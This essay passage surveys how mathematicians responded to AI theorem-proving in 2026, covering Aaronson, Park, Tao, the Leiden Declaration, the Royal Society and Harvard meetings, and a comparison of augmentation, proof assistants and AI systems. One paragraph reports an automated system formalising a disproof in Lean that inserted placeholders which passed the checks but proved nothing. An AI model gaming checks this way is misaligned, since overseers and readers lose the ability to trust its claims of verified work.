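Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement that he expected nobody would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He said human mathematicians were "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". He had been more cautious in 2020, in a remark that Harris quoted the next year. He thought then that computers might someday replace people in all of mathematical research, but that by that time they might also be able to replace musicians and science journalists.

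His 2026 claim is narrower because it concerns only proofs. It fits famous problems well but is less certain for others, since OpenAI's October run left most of its problems unsolved. Still, AI is clearly improving, and opinions about it quickly go out of date. *From Solvers to Research* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By the following August, he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

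Aaronson's and Bessis's views are compatible, because Aaronson writes about who finds the proofs and Bessis about what the proofs are for. A person could accept that machines will prove nearly everything and still want people to understand it. Bessis writes in his subtitle that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it", which is consistent with both views.

The two views do conflict if people learn to understand mathematics mainly by trying to prove things. If nobody then needed human proofs, fewer people might understand proofs. Rav's argument about the oracle lends some support to this, as does the Turkish experiment in which pupils with GPT-4 did well in practice but learned less.

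There is also evidence that mathematicians can learn from proofs they did not find. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, which checked the argument and put it into human terms. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. A week later, according to Kontorovich, other people used the ideas to settle the sum–product problem, a question about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. But these mathematicians had trained for years by proving theorems themselves, and nobody yet knows whether a student who mostly reads machine proofs will be able to build on them in the same way.

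Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon, offers a different reason not to despair. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist model", on which progress means working through a list of major problems, with a "generative encounter model", on which progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes. On the checklist model, Aaronson's dethroned mathematicians have little left to do. But if that model is wrong, mathematics would remain unfinished even after a machine had completed the list, though the new questions would not necessarily have to come from people.

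### Who will keep the subject going

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) compares mathematical understanding with clean water, which people notice only when something goes wrong. He writes: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." The capacity belongs to a community whose members take years to train, so a country that gives it up cannot quickly buy it back.

Park, writing about the United States, gives examples of the decline:

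- In 2025 the administration proposed a cut to the National Science Foundation that analysts put at more than 70 per cent for the mathematical sciences. Congress rejected most of it, but the agency had meanwhile taken back more than $14 million in mathematics grants.
- George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026.
- Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30 per cent reduction.

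These figures show a shrinking profession, but federal budget cuts did most of the damage. Park says so, and suggests only that the cuts seem more reasonable to people who think machines can do the work. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, went further in the Philadelphia podcast, saying that people were using AI as a pretext, "a Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism", to cut science they wanted to cut anyway.

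One of Park's arguments for keeping people involved is already dated. After the unit distance conjecture was disproved, one team tried to formalise the disproof with an automated system. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system inserted placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest theorems in the proof. Park concluded that formal proof depends on people who translate mathematics line by line, but by the autumn machines were doing much of that translation. His point that somebody has to know what the lines mean still holds, as Kevin Buzzard found when he compared OpenAI's Lean files with the accompanying papers.

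Park's other example is more durable. Researchers trained a small neural network to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. When they examined its inner workings, they found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, using a mathematical tool called the Fourier transform. They recognised the method only because they already knew Fourier analysis. Anyone inspecting much larger models will need at least as much mathematics, or will have to trust another machine to do it.

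#### Whether the values will hold still

Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, raised the subject well before most of his colleagues, organising a symposium in 2022 on how automation might change mathematics. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the symposium inspired the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* to commission a special issue. In the Philadelphia podcast, Venkatesh questioned whether proof was the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work as closer to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Vakil strongly agreed and said this was not new, because mathematicians had always valued understanding and storytelling and had only used various proxies for them.

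Venkatesh also doubted that it makes much sense to list what mathematicians value now and ask whether machines can do it, because using the machines will change what mathematicians value.

If Venkatesh is right, Tao's list describes only current goals, and machines will help to change them. The Argonne researchers' experience supports him, since working with the prover AURA changed their mathematical intuition. Vakil's claim that the underlying values have stayed the same is more comforting, but it doesn't explain why, as Bessis complains, the best jobs kept going to the people who proved the hardest theorems.

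#### Labour and ownership

Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of science, asked in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2024) how automation would change who does the work and who gets the credit. Harris had asked in his 2021 talk whether mathematics is an end in itself or a means to an end, which a competent machine might achieve just as well as a person. He also wanted a philosophy of mathematics that would help to "Resist concentration of wealth and power".

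Some of this has happened. A few companies produced the largest results of 2026, partly with models that nobody outside them can use. Harris's particular fear, that formal proof would become compulsory, has not come true. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to provide formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate".

Andrew Ng, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, rejects the models altogether in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026), for reasons that don't depend on the quality of their proofs. He objects to the water and electricity the models consume, the people and wildlife that data centres displace, and the conduct of the companies that make the models. He argues that even if these problems were solved, mathematicians would still need to change. Following William Thurston, he would redefine a mathematician as "somebody who strives to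 understand human understanding of mathematics" and change how people earn credit to match.

Ng's proposal does not depend on his opposition to AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two members of the MIT mathematics department who welcome AI, propose nearly the same thing in *Mathematics of the Future*. They see AI as a way to explore a much larger mathematical world, and expect it to end an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication lists. They would judge job candidates by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring as well as papers. They also ask for respect for "AI-vegan" colleagues who, like Ng, choose not to use AI.

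The weakness of all such redefinitions is that mathematicians cannot make funders accept them. A government or university that wanted theorems may not want to fund people to understand them. Park's argument that a country needs such people to check what machines do is meant for funders, unlike Ng's and Thurston's definitions.

### The meetings of 2026

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 trying to agree on a response. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, appeared in June. It makes 23 recommendations, including that authors disclose their tools, make reviewing easier and track down the sources of ideas that an AI system has used without attribution. When the International Congress discussed the declaration in July, most people in the room wanted mathematicians to experiment with new forms of publishing and did not want rules imposed from above.

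In his lecture at the congress, Tao urged mathematicians to act first. "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not", he said, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In the essay he proposes that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and writes, "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete".

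Four months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis became an awkward case for this rule. Read strictly, the rule required the proof to stay private until Levent Alpöge or somebody else could explain it. Other number theorists would have gone on working on a solved problem, and the people now trying to understand the proof would not have had access to it. The rule makes more sense for journals, which could publish the explained version and leave the rest in a public archive.

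In September 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking him to declare an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, reports that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. The signatories expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI", and their concern extended beyond mathematics. AI executives had warned of a 10 per cent chance that the technology would cause human extinction within a decade.

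Ben Green and Jon Keating, of the University of Oxford, convened a meeting at the society on 29 October. About 300 people filled the building and more than 700 joined online. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible "but much of what we value is under threat". The organisers wanted a constructive way forward. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories of the letter about human extinction had a conference in mind, and it is hard to see how this one could have answered them.

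A smaller meeting at Harvard the week before produced more specific advice. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. They asked departments to change what they reward, to put students and early-career researchers first, and to credit people who take part in large collaborations. They said that formal proof should supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject should guide the libraries. They also called for lasting partnerships with companies and governments, "guided by the mathematics community".

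Mathematicians can do most of this themselves because they run the hiring committees and journals, but they cannot guide a partnership with a company that does not need them. Their main leverage is probably that companies still want expert mathematicians to confirm and explain their machines' results. That leverage will weaken if the machines become able to explain the results without them.

### Three programmes compared

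The builders of proof assistants had more modest aims than the AI companies do. Lean Forward, a project led by the computer scientist Jasmin Blanchette in Amsterdam, aimed to make mathematicians "more productive and more confident in their results", in words Harris quotes. Buzzard's Xena project hoped to get mathematicians, especially undergraduates, to use such software at all. Both projects assumed that the user was a mathematician with a proof in mind. The SAM team had assumed the same in the 1960s, except that their program might also produce a formula the user did not expect.

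Each programme would leave people with something different if the machine were taken away. Engelbart's users would have kept the concepts, methods and training that he counted as parts of the system, though many of these would be of little use without the screen. Lean is free software, so nobody can easily withdraw it. If it did vanish, mathematicians would still have the blueprints, and Peter Scholze would still know why his proof works. A company can withdraw an AI model at any time, and outsiders never had access to some of the models behind the results of 2026. Without the models, people would keep the theorems, the Lean files that let anyone check them, and any methods they had learned from proofs such as those on unit distances and 3SUM.

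| | Augmentation in the 1960s | Proof assistants | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To let people think through problems that were too hard for them alone | To make proofs certain and, later, to build a shared library | For companies, a machine that solves problems and a product to sell; for many mathematicians, help with work they still understand |
| User | A researcher or programmer at a screen | At first specialists and their students; since about 2017 many mathematicians and volunteers as well | Company staff for the largest results; anyone with a subscription for the rest |
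| Measure of success | What the person and the machine can do together | Whether the kernel accepts the proof, and whether others can reuse it | Famous problems solved, and scores on tests |
| Who pays | Mainly ARPA and other US government agencies | Universities, public research funds, Microsoft and donors such as Alex Gerko | Investors and customers |
| What is left without the machine | Concepts, methods and training; for SAM, a lemma with a four-step proof | Blueprints, better definitions and a clearer view of some proofs | Theorems, formal proofs that anyone can check, and the methods people have learned from them |
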